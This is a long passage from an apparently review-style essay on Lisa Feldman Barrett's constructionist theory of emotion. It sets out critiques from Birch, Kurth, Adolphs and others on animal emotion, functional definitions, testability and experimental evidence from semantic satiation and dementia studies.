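Birch prefers to amend the theory. He keeps the claim that concepts shape emotional experience but drops the claim that instances of an emotion are similar only in abstract ways. In his "grounded" version, the brain builds emotions from real patterns in its own activity and in the body's signals, much as it builds smells from patterns in the response to chemicals.

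An expert wine taster experiences a wine differently from a novice because she has finer concepts with which to predict and sort its flavours. The things people call "citrus" do have something in common as stimuli, though it would be outlandish to claim that every smell is a mixture of five to seven basic smells. The common feature is hard to specify because very different molecules can smell alike and similar molecules can smell different. Birch suggests that fear, similarly, may involve any of several circuits, and that people notice only some of these patterns, partly for social reasons.

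Many animals could then form their own emotion concepts, as they plausibly form concepts of smells, but their concepts need not match ours. A dog might have a concept of lavender, but only if lavender mattered to dogs, and Birch urges the same caution about concepts of fear and anger.

Barrett and Lida also classify a scent as an abstract category, which complicates the comparison. Different chemicals can bind to the same receptors and produce the same smell, so they are grouped by their function. If grouping by function is enough for abstraction, dogs are very good at it, and Barrett can no longer exclude them from emotion just by saying that emotion concepts are abstract. She has to rely on the "magnitude" of the abstraction, for which she gives no measure.

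Birch's version has its own weakness, because smell has known receptors but nobody has found their equivalent for fear. He concedes that researchers have not identified the patterns from outside, for instance with brain imaging, and says they should not expect to do so easily. The common basis he proposes for fear may therefore be very hard to detect. His amendment shows that someone can keep most of Barrett's theory and still allow for animal emotions, but it does not show that animals have them.

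### Feeling bad without being afraid

Birch argues that even if Barrett is right about animals, it does not follow that people may treat them as they like. An animal without emotions may still have valenced experiences (ones that feel good or bad), which is enough for moral consideration under several major ethical theories. Utilitarians count pleasure and suffering. Christine Korsgaard, who develops Kant's ethics, holds that animals value their ends through such experiences. Martha Nussbaum extends justice to any creature that strives for things and feels it when others thwart it. None of these views requires the creature to categorise its suffering as fear. The same reasoning would apply to a baby who has not yet learned any emotion concepts.

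An animal that cannot sort its feelings into kinds would not necessarily have poorer experiences than humans do. It might still notice tiny changes in its feelings, have several at once, or feel them more intensely than people do. Birch does see a practical problem, since relieving fear calls for different measures from relieving boredom, and people who cannot tell which an animal has may not know how to help it.

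Constructionists generally agree that many animals have affect. Eliza Bliss-Moreau, a former student of Barrett's, set out a constructionist approach to animal emotion in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion* (2017). She wanted researchers to stop reading human emotions into animals and to ask what emotions animals construct from affect and other ingredients. She thought most organisms other than plants probably have affect, and gave the example of bacteria, which move towards food and away from acid.

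Viola (2017), in a commentary also titled *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, objected that this repeats the mistake that constructionists find in their opponents. Barrett calls it a "mental inference fallacy" to conclude that a rat feels fear because it freezes. But Bliss-Moreau concluded that bacteria may have a rudimentary form of affect because they approach food. Psychologists established the dimensions of affect largely by asking people how they felt, which is impossible with bacteria or rats. Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, likewise describe verbal report as the gold standard for human feelings, though an indirect one, and note that other species cannot provide it. Viola adds that pleasantness and arousal are no easier to localise in brain imaging than fear or anger, so constructionists cannot claim that affect has a firmer biological basis.

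Barrett's remarks in the dialogue suggest a better argument than the one about bacteria. She says that affect comes from the brain regulating and sensing the body. All vertebrate brains do this, so all vertebrates may have affect, whatever their behaviour looks like. But Panksepp inferred in the same way that rats feel fear, from the brain circuits they share with people. If shared mechanisms are good evidence for affect, Barrett has to explain why they are not good evidence for fear. Viola's objection shows that constructionists have accepted weaker evidence for affect than for emotion, though not that animals lack affect.

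The latest version of the theory makes the contrast even harder to maintain. Birch relies on raw valence, which an animal could feel without applying any concept. Barrett and Lida now describe valence as an abstract feature that the brain computes while giving signals meaning. If they are right, an animal that feels bad is doing some abstract categorising. They can reply that feeling bad requires concepts only in the thin sense and that fear requires more, but then they need to explain why a rat can categorise something as "bad" but not as a "threat".

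### Is categorising a kind of recognition?

Adults have many emotion concepts, so in their case the difficulty is saying what it takes to use one. Kurth offers a moderate answer on behalf of constructionists. The concept of fear is a full folk theory of fear, but to apply it a person need only recognise, perhaps unconsciously, that her situation and bodily feelings fall under it. He argues that even this modest requirement gives the wrong results.

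Kurth imagines ordering a decaffeinated coffee, getting a regular one by mistake, and becoming jittery while reading about foreign policy. If the barista remarks that he seems uneasy about the article and he agrees, then according to the theory he has categorised his state as fear and is therefore afraid. If the barista apologises for the mix-up instead, he is only feeling the effects of caffeine. Kurth finds it odd that a chance remark should decide which emotion he has, or whether he has one at all.

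This objection is strongest against Barrett's older conceptual act theory, in which the feeling came first. In the current version, the brain is already predicting before the barista speaks, and agreeing with a remark differs from preparing for a threat. The remark could still frighten the listener if it led his brain to expect danger, but that result is less odd because people do frighten one another by what they say.

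Kurth also objects that constructionists cannot allow for unconscious emotions. For example, an author may refuse to discuss his book because he fears criticism, without realising that he is afraid. In one set of experiments, people who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them then drank more of an unfamiliar drink, and people who saw angry faces drank less, though they denied feeling any emotion. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (Kret, Massen and de Waal, 2022) allows for such cases in people and animals by separating emotions from feelings. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, another constructionist, rejects unconscious emotion as a contradiction. Barrett does not reject it, since she says that an emotion may or may not include awareness of it. The drinking experiments are also weak evidence for unconscious joy or anger in particular, because a vague good or bad feeling could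 have the same effect.

Kurth's better evidence is about behaviour. If categorising a feeling as anxiety shapes what people do, persuading them that the feeling is something else should change their behaviour. Researchers have tried this with nervous public speakers by telling them that a pill was making them uneasy. In one study, the speakers stuttered less and seemed less apprehensive, but two other studies found no such difference. Even the positive result is ambiguous, because thinking about the pill may have distracted the speakers from their audience.

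In other experiments, political scientists gave people an invented news story that challenged their views, asked how it made them feel, and let them browse links to arguments on both sides. Angry people would be expected to look for arguments that support their own view, and anxious people to look more evenly. People roughly did this when the story was about affirmative action or economic policy. When it was about immigration, people searched as angry people do whether they had reported anger or anxiety. Kurth suggests that the immigration story set off both emotions, and that anger determined how people searched, whatever they called their state. Constructionists could answer that some people's reports did not match the way their brains had categorised the episode, or that anxiety about immigration prepares people for confrontation. Both sides are explaining the result after the fact. But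 the constructionist answers create a bigger problem, because if neither people's reports nor their behaviour reveals which concept their brains used, the experiment cannot show that the concept made any difference.

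## Can emotions be identified by what they do?

Adolphs proposes identifying emotions by their causes and effects rather than by concepts, which might be better if neither a person's report nor her behaviour shows which concept her brain used. On his view, fear is the internal state that threats typically produce and that makes an animal hide, flee or defend itself. His proposal is both an objection to Barrett's theory and an alternative to it, since two episodes of fear can involve different neurons and still have the same function, as clockwork and quartz watches both tell the time.

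### States, feelings, concepts and attributions

Adolphs, in *How should neuroscience study emotions?* (2017), complains that researchers use the word "emotion" for several things at once. When he is angry, he usually also feels angry and thinks of himself as angry, and someone watching him may judge that he is angry. He separates these:

- The emotion state is the internal condition that causes the behaviour.
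- The feeling is the conscious experience of being in that state.
- The emotion concept is what lets a person think and talk about anger.
- The attribution is a judgement that some person or animal is angry.

Adolphs wants science to start with the emotional state. Researchers can question people or scan their brains to learn what they think about planets, he argues, but they need a telescope to learn about planets. In the same way, studying emotion concepts is not yet studying emotions. He points out that scientists already treat vision like this. Most people think of seeing as a conscious experience, yet researchers also study visual processing in people with blindsight, who respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

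Adolphs argues that having the concept of fear is not enough to make someone afraid. His evidence is a patient known as S.M., who has damage on both sides of her brain to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. She can explain that frightened people scream and run, and that being chased by a bear would make someone afraid. But in threatening situations she does not avoid the danger, her body does not react as other people's do, and she reports no fear. Adolphs adds that if having the concept of an emotion were enough to produce it, depressed people could become happy by thinking about happiness.

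Barrett answers this in the long version of *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* by distinguishing using a concept to guide perception and action from being able to describe it. S.M. can describe fear but may be unable to use the concept in this way. Even if she can, having the concept without the fear would not refute Barrett's claim that concepts are necessary for fear. To refute it, Adolphs needs a creature that is afraid but has no concept of fear, and he proposes a cat.

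### The hissing cat

Adolphs takes it as obvious that a hissing cat is in some emotion state, although it presumably has no concept of emotion and nobody knows what it feels. It is less obvious which state the cat is in, because hissing is compatible with fear, anger or both. To find out, a researcher would have to change the circumstances and see what the cat does next. If the cat is hissing at a dog from a corner, for example, the researcher could open a door behind the cat. A frightened cat should leave, but an angry one might stay and attack.

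To explain why this is an emotion and not a reflex, Adolphs and the neurobiologist David Anderson list features that emotions tend to have. They place emotions between reflexes, which rigidly connect a stimulus to a response, and deliberate planning, which is more flexible. Barrett disputes almost every item on the list. The table applies seven of the features to a cat that meets a dog and gives her relevant objection for each.

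| Feature | How the cat might show it | Barrett's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | It hides while the dog is far away and flees as the dog gets closer | Intensity is not the same as arousal, since people can be intensely calm |
| Valence | Its state is negative and favours withdrawal | Animals can approach or withdraw in both anger and fear |
| Persistence | It stays on edge after the dog has gone | Any brain state can persist |
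| Learning | After a bite, it also reacts to the jingle of the dog's collar | Brains are always learning, whether or not emotion is involved |
| Flexibility | Other threats have the same effect, and it may hide, hiss or run | Varied actions do not imply one central state behind them |
| Priority over behaviour | It stops eating when it sees the dog | Any strong, unexpected signal might interrupt behaviour |
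| Coordination | Its heart, fur, posture and voice change together | Most tests have failed to find a coordinated profile for each emotion |

Several of these objections point out that things other than emotions have the same feature. That would refute a definition that required each feature to be unique to emotions. *In search of emotions* (Barrett, 2019), a review of Adolphs and Anderson's book, says that they believe in "necessary and sufficient features". But Adolphs had written in 2017 that the features on his list are not necessary and sufficient conditions. He expects emotions to have most of them together. The objection about coordination is more serious, because if the cat's heart, posture and voice do not change together, there is less reason to think that a single state causes these changes.

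Such a loose list makes it hard to say which states are emotions. Hunger is also unpleasant, persistent and able to take over behaviour. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, does not count it as an emotion because it is not about anything in the animal's surroundings. He now thinks that emotions inherited valence and priority from reflexes, and that scalability and the ability to link many triggers to many responses begin to distinguish emotions from reflexes. The courtship displays of birds fall between the two, since they persist and unfold in complex sequences but tend to be all-or-none. He accepts that where to draw the line may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery".

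This concedes something to Barrett, who argues that scientists stipulate what emotions are and then mistake the stipulation for a discovery. *Animal emotion*, a review of comparative research, supports her. It classes definitions like Anderson and Adolphs's as prescriptive, because researchers choose key features of human emotion and define animal emotion by them. Researchers who choose different features reach different conclusions about which animals have emotions. Some still use the features as working criteria, even for flies, as in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*. But even if researchers have to stipulate which states count as emotions, it is a factual question whether a single state makes the cat stop eating, hide, and flinch at noises ten minutes later.

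### Agreement and correctness

Adolphs's main objection to Barrett is that "affective neuroscience needs objective criteria for emotions", as the subtitle of his *Reply to Barrett* (2017) puts it. In his dialogue with Barrett, he explains that a criterion should be public, so that other people can check it. This rules out how an emotion feels. It also rules out Barrett's own test, which is whether the brain has reused past instances of anger to build the present one. Adolphs would instead look at what caused the state and how it affects behaviour and other mental states.

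Barrett argues that his criteria are not objective either. Suppose she sees a motionless rat and infers that it is confused and vigilant, while he infers that it is afraid. She asks who is right. If a roomful of scientists agreed with him, that would show that their judgements were reliable, meaning that different observers reach the same answer, but not that they were valid, meaning that the answer is correct.

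In her 2019 review, Barrett describes this as a catch-22. Adolphs and Anderson want a science of emotion that does not depend on human experience and that covers flies, octopuses and people. Because these animals have such different nervous systems, fear has to be defined in abstract, functional terms. But human observers infer abstract functions by drawing on their own experience.

Barrett is right that observers can agree and still be wrong, but Adolphs does not have to rely on agreement, because the two descriptions of the rat predict different behavior. A confused rat should begin to explore after it has had time to look around, while a frightened one should run for shelter and avoid the place the next day. Barrett partly accepts this. She writes that researchers could in principle discover an emotion's function from data, given enough people, time and contexts, but that the result would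 still depend on observers because people infer goals rather than measure them.

Adolphs replies in the dialogue that astronomers also infer stars from what their telescopes show. Barrett answers that something exists which the concept of a star describes well. Adolphs says he would be content if emotions were as objective as stars, but Barrett says they are not, because scientists can measure an attack but cannot say objectively that it was anger. Since both cases involve inference, she needs a further reason to treat them differently. Such a reason is harder to give because she says in her review that even electrons and quarks do not exist separately from the scientists who study them, and few functionalists would object to emotions being as real as electrons.

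In response to the comparison with planets, Barrett says that celestial bodies exist independently of observers but planets do not, as astronomers showed when they reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet. Reclassifying Pluto did not change its mass or orbit, however. Adolphs himself expects scientists to revise words such as "fear", and he can accept such revisions as long as the states being categorized are real.

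One of his own arguments is weaker. He tells Barrett that people could never communicate about emotions without objective criteria, but they communicate about money, whose value depends on agreement. Barrett says she has never claimed that her own use of "fear" is objectively right.

### Hearts and coffee-makers

Adolphs uses the heart as an example of something with an objective function. Its function is to pump blood, he says, which is why people call a mechanical pump that does the same job an artificial heart. Barrett replies that a lung specialist might say the heart's function is to bring oxygen to the tissues, while a hormone specialist might say it is to bring them glucose and hormones. She then asks whether a coffee-maker's function is to make coffee or to prop up cookbooks. Adolphs calls the cookbook example a joke, because nobody designed the machine for that. He agrees that a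 thing can have more than one function but denies that its functions are arbitrary.

The heart example shows that an observer's interests can determine which effects are worth mentioning, but not that functions depend on observers. The heart delivers both oxygen and glucose by pumping the blood that carries them, so the two specialists don't disagree. Each mentions the effect that matters to their work, but the heart would have both effects even if there were no specialists. Even the coffee-maker really does hold up the books, whether or not an observer finds that worth mentioning.

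Anger is a harder case than the heart. The many functions Barrett gives it, from removing an obstacle to winning a negotiation, do not obviously all depend on one activity, as delivering oxygen and glucose depends on pumping. Adolphs could look for such an activity, and putting pressure on someone to give way might cover most of the functions. He could also treat some of them as later uses of a state that evolved for something else, like keeping cookbooks on the coffee-maker.

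Adolphs could also divide anger into several states. He is willing to do this with fear, partly because S.M., who seems unafraid of outside threats, panics when inhaling carbon dioxide makes her feel that she is suffocating. If he divided anger, he would have to admit that the English word does not pick out a single function. He could still keep functional states, which Barrett also accepts for individual instances of anger. They disagree about what makes many instances belong to one category. At the end of the dialogue, he says he does not know how to solve a problem she has found, which is how to pick the "correct" function.

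### Does evolution settle which functions count?

Adolphs's most promising answer is that evolution determines an emotion's function. If fear evolved to protect animals from threats, then that is its function, whatever else it does. Barrett objects that this is teleology, explaining something by its purpose, which she regards as poor causal reasoning. She accepts that eyes widen to expand peripheral vision, but not that they widen in fear to detect threats, because the second claim attributes a psychological goal to a physical change.

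But an evolutionary claim about function can mean that ancestors with this kind of state escaped predators more often, and that their descendants have it for that reason. Such a claim attributes no purpose to anything, and it is true or false regardless of who believes it. Scientists may be uncertain about it because they have to infer it, as they have to infer what killed the dinosaurs, but in both cases the answer doesn't depend on the observer.

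However, Adolphs and Andler acknowledge in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018) that researchers have worked out only a handful of such accounts in any detail. The accounts of disgust and fear usually divide each emotion into subtypes, such as disgust at food, at other people and at immoral acts. Natural selection could also have favoured one state for several of its effects. An appeal to evolution might therefore rule out something like the cookbooks but still leave several possible functions of anger, with no way to choose among them.

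Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler defend functionalism as a method, without trying to say what each emotion is for. They imagine alien scientists with no notion of conscious experience studying animals on Earth. The aliens could explain reflexes without mentioning mental states, but to explain more complex behaviour they would need latent variables, hidden states inferred from what they observe. Some of these would roughly match what people call emotions. Adolphs and Andler also set feelings aside, because researchers have no agreed way to measure them in animals or infants, and make no claim about what emotions ultimately are. Because their claims are so limited, they avoid the complaint that a functional account leaves out what fear feels like, but they also have no reply yet to Barrett's list of the functions of anger.

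Adolphs and Andler make the strange claim that an exact physical copy of a person, created a moment ago, would have no emotions because it would have no history. In a published reply, Scarantino argues that they have confused a state's causal-role function, which is what it does now, with its etiological function, which is the past benefit that explains why it exists. The copy would scream and run just as the original would, so on the causal-role notion it could be afraid. The aliens could also explain all the behaviour they saw without knowing its history. Scarantino advises Adolphs and Andler to keep to causal roles.

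Adolphs and Andler reply that they need both notions of function, because without the historical one nobody could tell when an emotion was malfunctioning. They add that a laboratory rat gains no survival advantage from fearing a tone that precedes a shock, but they still call its state fear because of what such states did for rats in the wild.

Scarantino's distinction exposes a difficulty in Adolphs's case against Barrett. Adolphs offers publicly observable criteria for emotions, but he also says that there is a fact about which of their functions count. Observing the present causes and effects of anger does not show which of those effects are its proper functions. Its evolutionary history might, but nobody can observe that history. Adolphs can combine the two positions only if what a state does today is good evidence of what it evolved to do. That assumption is reasonable for a cat hissing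 at a dog, but much less safe for a lawyer whose anger wins her a negotiation.

Scarantino also doubts that one theory can cover both the brief, intense emotions that many species share and the longer, milder ones that depend on language. He suggests a separate theory for each. Adolphs could then be right about the cat and Barrett about the lawyer. Adolphs and Andler see no need for two theories, since duration and intensity are matters of degree.

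### Is Barrett's theory only about feelings?

In the dialogue, Adolphs also says that Barrett's theory seems to him to be about conscious feelings, not emotions. If so, they would be studying different things and need not disagree. Barrett calls this a common misperception, since her theory covers the racing heart as well as the dread. She accepts that people can have emotions they are not aware of, but she thinks that emotion requires consciousness. In her view, the woman on the dark street might be too absorbed in the man in the doorway to notice that she is afraid, but she could not be afraid while unconscious.

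More recently, Adolphs has called the theory a theory of emotion concepts instead. This is closer to Barrett's own vocabulary, but they use "concept" differently. By a concept of fear, Adolphs means the knowledge that lets S.M. talk about fear. Barrett means a plan for action, which she describes in the dialogue as "a functional state of fear" and which Adolphs would call an emotion state. They therefore offer rival explanations of the woman's quickening pace. Adolphs attributes it to an evolved kind of state that other animals share, while Barrett attributes it to a plan that the woman's brain has assembled from past episodes.

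Barrett says that human inference helps to construct emotions, while Adolphs says it only identifies them. When the inference takes place in the woman's own brain, a functionalist could include it among the causes of her fear. But the inference that the cat's state is fear takes place in the observer's brain. As with Birch's filmed mouse, the observer's inference cannot be what makes the cat stop eating when the dog appears.

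## Can the theory be tested and found false?

Critics complain that a constructionist could explain any result. Suppose researchers show a snake to a hundred people and measure their heart rates. If some hearts speed up and others slow down, the constructionist will say that instances of fear vary, as the theory predicts. If all hundred speed up, she can say that these people have similar bodies, grew up in the same culture and had the same need to get away, so their brains constructed similar instances of fear.

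A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it. Barrett (2015), in *Ten common misconceptions about Psychological construction Theories of emotion*, answers that her kind of theory is unfalsifiable only "by the standards of traditional emotion theories". Basic emotion theory predicts a pattern for each emotion, and fails if researchers cannot find one. Constructionists make no claim about such patterns. Barrett allows that researchers may yet discover them, perhaps a separate set for each person, and says constructionists could explain them. She says the theory would be false if researchers could not verify the processes she proposes for how people come to perceive bodily changes as emotions.

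Her reply is coherent, but constructionists who accept it can't also count varied responses as evidence for their theory, because an observation can support a theory only if the opposite observation would have counted against it. Suppose basic emotion theory gives an 80 per cent chance that the hundred hearts will respond alike, and Barrett's theory gives 40 per cent. Varied responses then favour Barrett's theory by three to one (60 against 20), but uniform responses favour basic emotion theory by two to one (80 against 40). If Barrett's theory really made no prediction about hearts, varied responses would still count against basic emotion theory, but they would support Adolphs's functionalism as much as hers.

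### Basic emotion theory bends too

Birch describes the dispute as a deadlock, because each side can accommodate the findings that seem to favour the other. For example, some languages have emotion words with no English equivalent. Danish has *hygge*, the cosiness of eating or drinking with friends or family, and Japanese has *koi no yokan*, the feeling on first meeting someone that you will inevitably fall in love with them. Such words seem to count against a theory with a short universal list of emotions, but basic emotion theorists say only that some emotions are basic, and they can treat the rest as blends. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, for example, has proposed that contempt blends anger with disgust, and exhilaration blends joy with fear. Cultures may differ in which blends they favour, and also in their rules about which emotions people should show.

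Constructionists can be just as flexible in explaining similarities across cultures. Translators can find counterparts for "anger" and "fear" in more than two thousand languages, which seems to support the theory of basic emotions. A constructionist can answer that people everywhere face threats that call for vigilance or escape, so many cultures have arrived at a similar concept.

Birch thinks that some of the most persuasive evidence for constructionism comes from emotional granularity, the ability to distinguish finely among one's own emotions. Some people can say only that they feel bad, while others can tell whether they are anxious, weary or jaded. Barrett holds that the finer concepts change the experience itself, as they do for a wine taster. A basic emotion theorist can reply that everyone has the same blends of emotion, and that some people are better at identifying the emotions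 in them.

The usual measure of emotional granularity relies on self-reports, so it does not distinguish differences in people's emotions from differences in how they describe them. Researchers ask people to rate their emotions on many occasions and check whether they use related words, such as "sad" and "angry", differently from one occasion to the next. Someone who gives both words the same rating every time scores low. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley reported in a 2021 paper that granularity increases when people take part in intensive monitoring of their daily lives, but that increase could also reflect a change in their emotions or only in how they describe them. A better test would teach people finer emotion concepts and then look for changes in their bodies and behaviour as well as in their choice of words.

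Barrett's theory is no easier to test just because basic emotion theorists can also explain away evidence against their own. But they have given up at least one specific claim. Van Heijst and colleagues note that basic emotion researchers no longer look for a single brain region for each emotion, after constructionists and others failed to find such regions. They still assume that some emotions evolved to meet particular threats, but they have changed their view of how the brain produces them.

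### What would count against the theory?

Constructionists have also kept their view despite a failed experiment. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and told only some of them what the drug would do. Those who had no explanation for their arousal tended to take on the mood of an actor in the room, who behaved either euphorically or angrily. According to Barrett, later attempts to repeat the result failed. She does not count this against constructionism, because her theory does not say that people first feel unexplained arousal and then look for a label.

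That is fair, since constructionists share only the core assumption of general-purpose ingredients. One experiment is unlikely to refute an assumption that general, but it can refute a specific hypothesis added to it. The table lists five such hypotheses that constructionists have drawn, or could draw, from the theory.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | How a constructionist might resist |
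|---|---|---|
| Learning an emotion concept changes the emotional response | Children's bodies and actions respond to threats in the same way before and after they learn the concept of fear | The children already had a simpler concept |
| A person who loses an emotion concept loses the emotion but keeps affect | A patient without the concepts of fear and anger still responds to threats and insults in distinct ways | The patient can still use the concepts but cannot describe them |
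| Words help people to learn emotion categories | People learn new categories just as well without words | Words help only some learners |
| Finer concepts produce finer emotions | Training changes people's descriptions but not their bodily responses or actions | Researchers measured the wrong responses |
| Responses vary with the situation, the body's needs and past experience | Knowing these things does not help researchers to predict a person's response | Researchers overlooked something relevant |

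Any reply in the last column might be correct in a particular case, but it becomes a problem when constructionists choose it only after seeing the result.

Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested the theory on infants, so the first prediction remains open. The third had a setback in an experiment by Hoemann, Gendron and Barrett (2022), which van Heijst and colleagues describe. American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving them the names as feedback did not help. Barrett's group thus made a prediction that could fail, and published the result. The result does limited damage to the theory, which gives words their largest role in infancy, because adults can build a new category out of the many emotion concepts they already have and infants cannot.

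West and colleagues propose another contrast, concerning memory. On their account, basic emotion theorists expect an emotion such as fear to have one characteristic effect on what people remember, while constructionists expect the effect to depend on which response a person's brain predicts will work best in the situation. The constructionist prediction could be found false only if researchers identify that response beforehand. If they infer it from what people remembered, any pattern of memory will fit.

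### Repeating a word until it loses its meaning

The second prediction in the table is the most distinctive, and researchers have tried to test it by making emotion words or concepts harder to use. One method is semantic satiation, in which a person repeats a word until it temporarily loses its meaning.

*The role of language in emotion* (Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, 2015) describes one such experiment. Participants said a relevant emotion word, such as "anger", aloud 30 times and then saw a face, such as a scowling one. Later in the trial, they judged a face. People are normally quicker to judge a face they have just seen, an effect known as perceptual priming. This advantage was smaller after participants repeated the emotion word than after they repeated an unrelated abstract word, such as "idea", so boredom or a tired voice can't easily explain the difference. Since priming of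 this kind probably depends on the visual cortex, Lindquist and colleagues infer that emotion words affect how people see a face as well as what they call it.

Good evidence that satiation affects the processing of meaning comes from the N400, an electrical brain response that is usually larger when a word does not fit what came before. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* (2023) describes an experiment in which the N400 differed less between related and unrelated words after participants had met the first word 30 times, whether they read or heard it. Ströberg and colleagues later varied the font and letter case of the repeated words and concluded that the effect came from the words' meaning, not their appearance.

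However, someone who repeats the word "anger" until it seems meaningless may still have the concept of anger. Ströberg, Andersen and Wiens (2017), in *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation*, write that separating a word from its meaning leaves "a meaningless sound and a nameless concept". Barrett says that emotion requires the concept, not the word. The priming result therefore supports the claim that words influence the perception of faces, but if satiation had made no difference, Barrett could have said that the concept was intact.

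### Patients who lose their concepts

Semantic dementia comes closer to removing the concept itself. It is a degenerative disease, mainly of the left anterior temporal lobe, in which people lose their knowledge of what things are. A patient may no longer know what a zebra is, whether she sees a picture of one or hears the name.

Lindquist, Gendron, Barrett and Dickerson (2014) asked three such patients to sort photographs of posed faces into piles, a task that does not require emotion words. The patients separated pleasant from unpleasant faces but did not separate anger, disgust, fear and sadness from one another. The theory predicts this result if affect survives the loss of emotion concepts. However, the sample is very small, and larger studies of dementia make the result harder to interpret.

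People with other dementias also have trouble recognising emotions in faces. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gave three tests of facial emotion to 12 people with semantic dementia, 17 with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 36 healthy people. All three patient groups were similarly impaired. *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions* reports the same pattern. Healthy people scored about 83 per cent on angry faces, compared with 60 for people with semantic dementia, 58 for people with the behavioural form and 56 for people with a dementia that mainly disrupts fluent speech. The patient groups did not differ significantly from one another on any emotion.

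So a low score does not show that lost concepts are the cause. But Miller and colleagues concluded that different cognitive deficits lay behind the similar scores, so concept loss could still explain the errors in semantic dementia.

*A tale of two hemispheres* tested this possibility more directly by comparing 12 patients whose disease mainly affected the left side of the brain with 10 whose disease mainly affected the right. The right-sided group had more trouble recognising happiness and anger. Their trouble with anger remained after statistical adjustment for how well each patient processed faces and meanings, which suggests that general concept loss was not the only cause. When the patients watched videos that supplied more context, however, the two groups did equally well. Both results are uncertain because the study included so few patients.

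Research on colour raises a doubt about the sorting task. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, found that people with semantic dementia could tell apart slightly different colours but had trouble grouping colours into categories. Likewise, a patient who puts an angry face and a sad face in the same pile may still see that they differ. The study partly supports each side. The patients' perception and memory were impaired for colours between red, green and blue, so losing concepts can affect perception. But red, green and blue themselves were spared, and a basic emotion theorist would expect a few emotions to be spared in the same way.

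### Do these experiments test emotion?

The participants in these experiments looked at pictures of other people. Barrett thinks the brain uses the same processes to perceive another person's emotion as to make its own, so the results bear on her theory. But her boldest claim is about feeling afraid, and someone who can't recognise fear in a photograph might still be terrified of a snake.

A more direct test would study how people with semantic dementia respond to threats, losses and insults. Adolphs's patient S.M. can explain fear but does not seem to feel it when faced with outside danger. Barrett's theory would be hard to defend if researchers found the reverse, a patient who had lost the concept of fear but still backed away from a snake, stayed wary afterwards, and responded quite differently to an insult. A milder version could use semantic satiation, in which repeating a word temporarily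 weakens its meaning. Researchers could have people repeat "fear" 30 times, frighten them, and see whether their heart activity and movements changed.

Barrett could respond to the case of the dementia patient as she did to that of S.M., by saying that describing a concept and using it are different abilities. The reply is reasonable, but it would mean that no such patient could count against the theory unless researchers had agreed beforehand how to tell that someone has lost a concept. If the only sign of the loss is that the patient is no longer afraid, the test is circular.

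Barrett's own account of the ingredients of emotion makes a clean test even harder. In her 2015 chapter, she argues that the systems behind emotion cannot be manipulated or studied independently, because the state of each depends on the state of the whole. If so, damage to a patient's concepts will also alter the patient's affect and attention, and researchers cannot be sure which change affected the patient's emotions. This uncertainty applies to results that favor constructionism as well as to results that challenge it.

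### The exchange of 2025

Van Heijst and colleagues proposed that the two theories explain different things, in which case some of these tests would be unnecessary. They reached this view using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for, and how it evolved. They also adopted the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's definitions, in which an emotion is a response to an outside event that regulates the body and promotes survival, and a feeling is the mental representation of the bodily changes involved. On these definitions, they took basic emotion theory to be about emotion and Barrett's theory to be about feeling. They thought both theories gave much the same account of what emotions are good for, which is guiding an animal towards actions that help it survive and do well.

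Barrett and fifteen colleagues rejected this division as a misrepresentation of the theory, and added that the two theories require different methods of evaluation.

In their reply, *Beyond right and wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) declined to debate who was right. They agreed with Barrett's group that feeling is closely connected to emotion, but maintained that an emotion can occur without a feeling. For example, people smile with many different feelings, but in aggressive encounters, drawing back the lips seems to signal submission or appeasement in both people and other primates. Researchers could study what the movement does in such encounters without first deciding what anyone feels.

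Research on the smile is a good example of work that both camps could use. Barrett accepts that mammals have specific circuits for actions such as freezing and fleeing, and denies only that any of these is the circuit for a particular emotion. But the proposal is flawed as a general settlement, because if the theories explain different things, no experiment can favour one over the other, and both can be charged with being untestable. The theories also disagree about why the woman's heart speeds up on the dark street. Damasio's definition lets van Heijst and colleagues call this reaction an emotion whatever concepts she has, but only evidence can settle whether a concept of fear helps to cause it.

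### Are the two camps talking past each other?

In *What's Real?*, Barrett and Theriault (2025) develop the idea that the theories are incommensurable, a term from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend for rival frameworks that lack common concepts and standards. They contrast the "typological" tradition, which predicts that episodes of anger will be much alike, with their own "relational" tradition, which predicts that they will vary.

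Barrett and Theriault conclude that evidence has failed to end the dispute between typologists and relational researchers partly because the disagreement is philosophical. Their example is a summary of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries matched scowling faces to anger more often than chance would predict. If new experiments using other methods failed to find the link, a typologist might suspect that something went wrong in them, while a relational researcher might suspect that people link scowls with anger only under the conditions of the earlier studies.

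This answers a crude form of the charge. Constructionists never predicted a single expression for anger, so the failure to find one doesn't count against their theory. They can also fairly use that failure against basic emotion theorists, whose theory can fail by their own standards whether or not anyone else shares them.

If calling the two theories incommensurable meant that no result could count against constructionism, it would concede that constructionism cannot be tested. But Kuhn himself held that incommensurable theories can be compared. Typologists and constructionists mean different things by "fear", but they can agree that a heart sped up or that a patient ran from a snake. Constructionists rely on such shared observations when they compare the theories directly. For example, *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022) used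 eight tests, specified in advance, to compare the two theories' predictions about brain activity, and found in favour of constructionism. If the theories were too different to compare, that result could not support either of them.

Barrett and Theriault also question whether psychologists can rely on the usual method of deriving a hypothesis and checking it against a sample. The method works only if the episodes in the sample are enough like those outside it, and in Barrett's view two episodes of fear may have little in common. This is a serious warning to researchers who frighten every participant in the same way and then generalise to all fear. It applies equally to constructionists who generalise from 30 repetitions of "anger" or from three patients with dementia.

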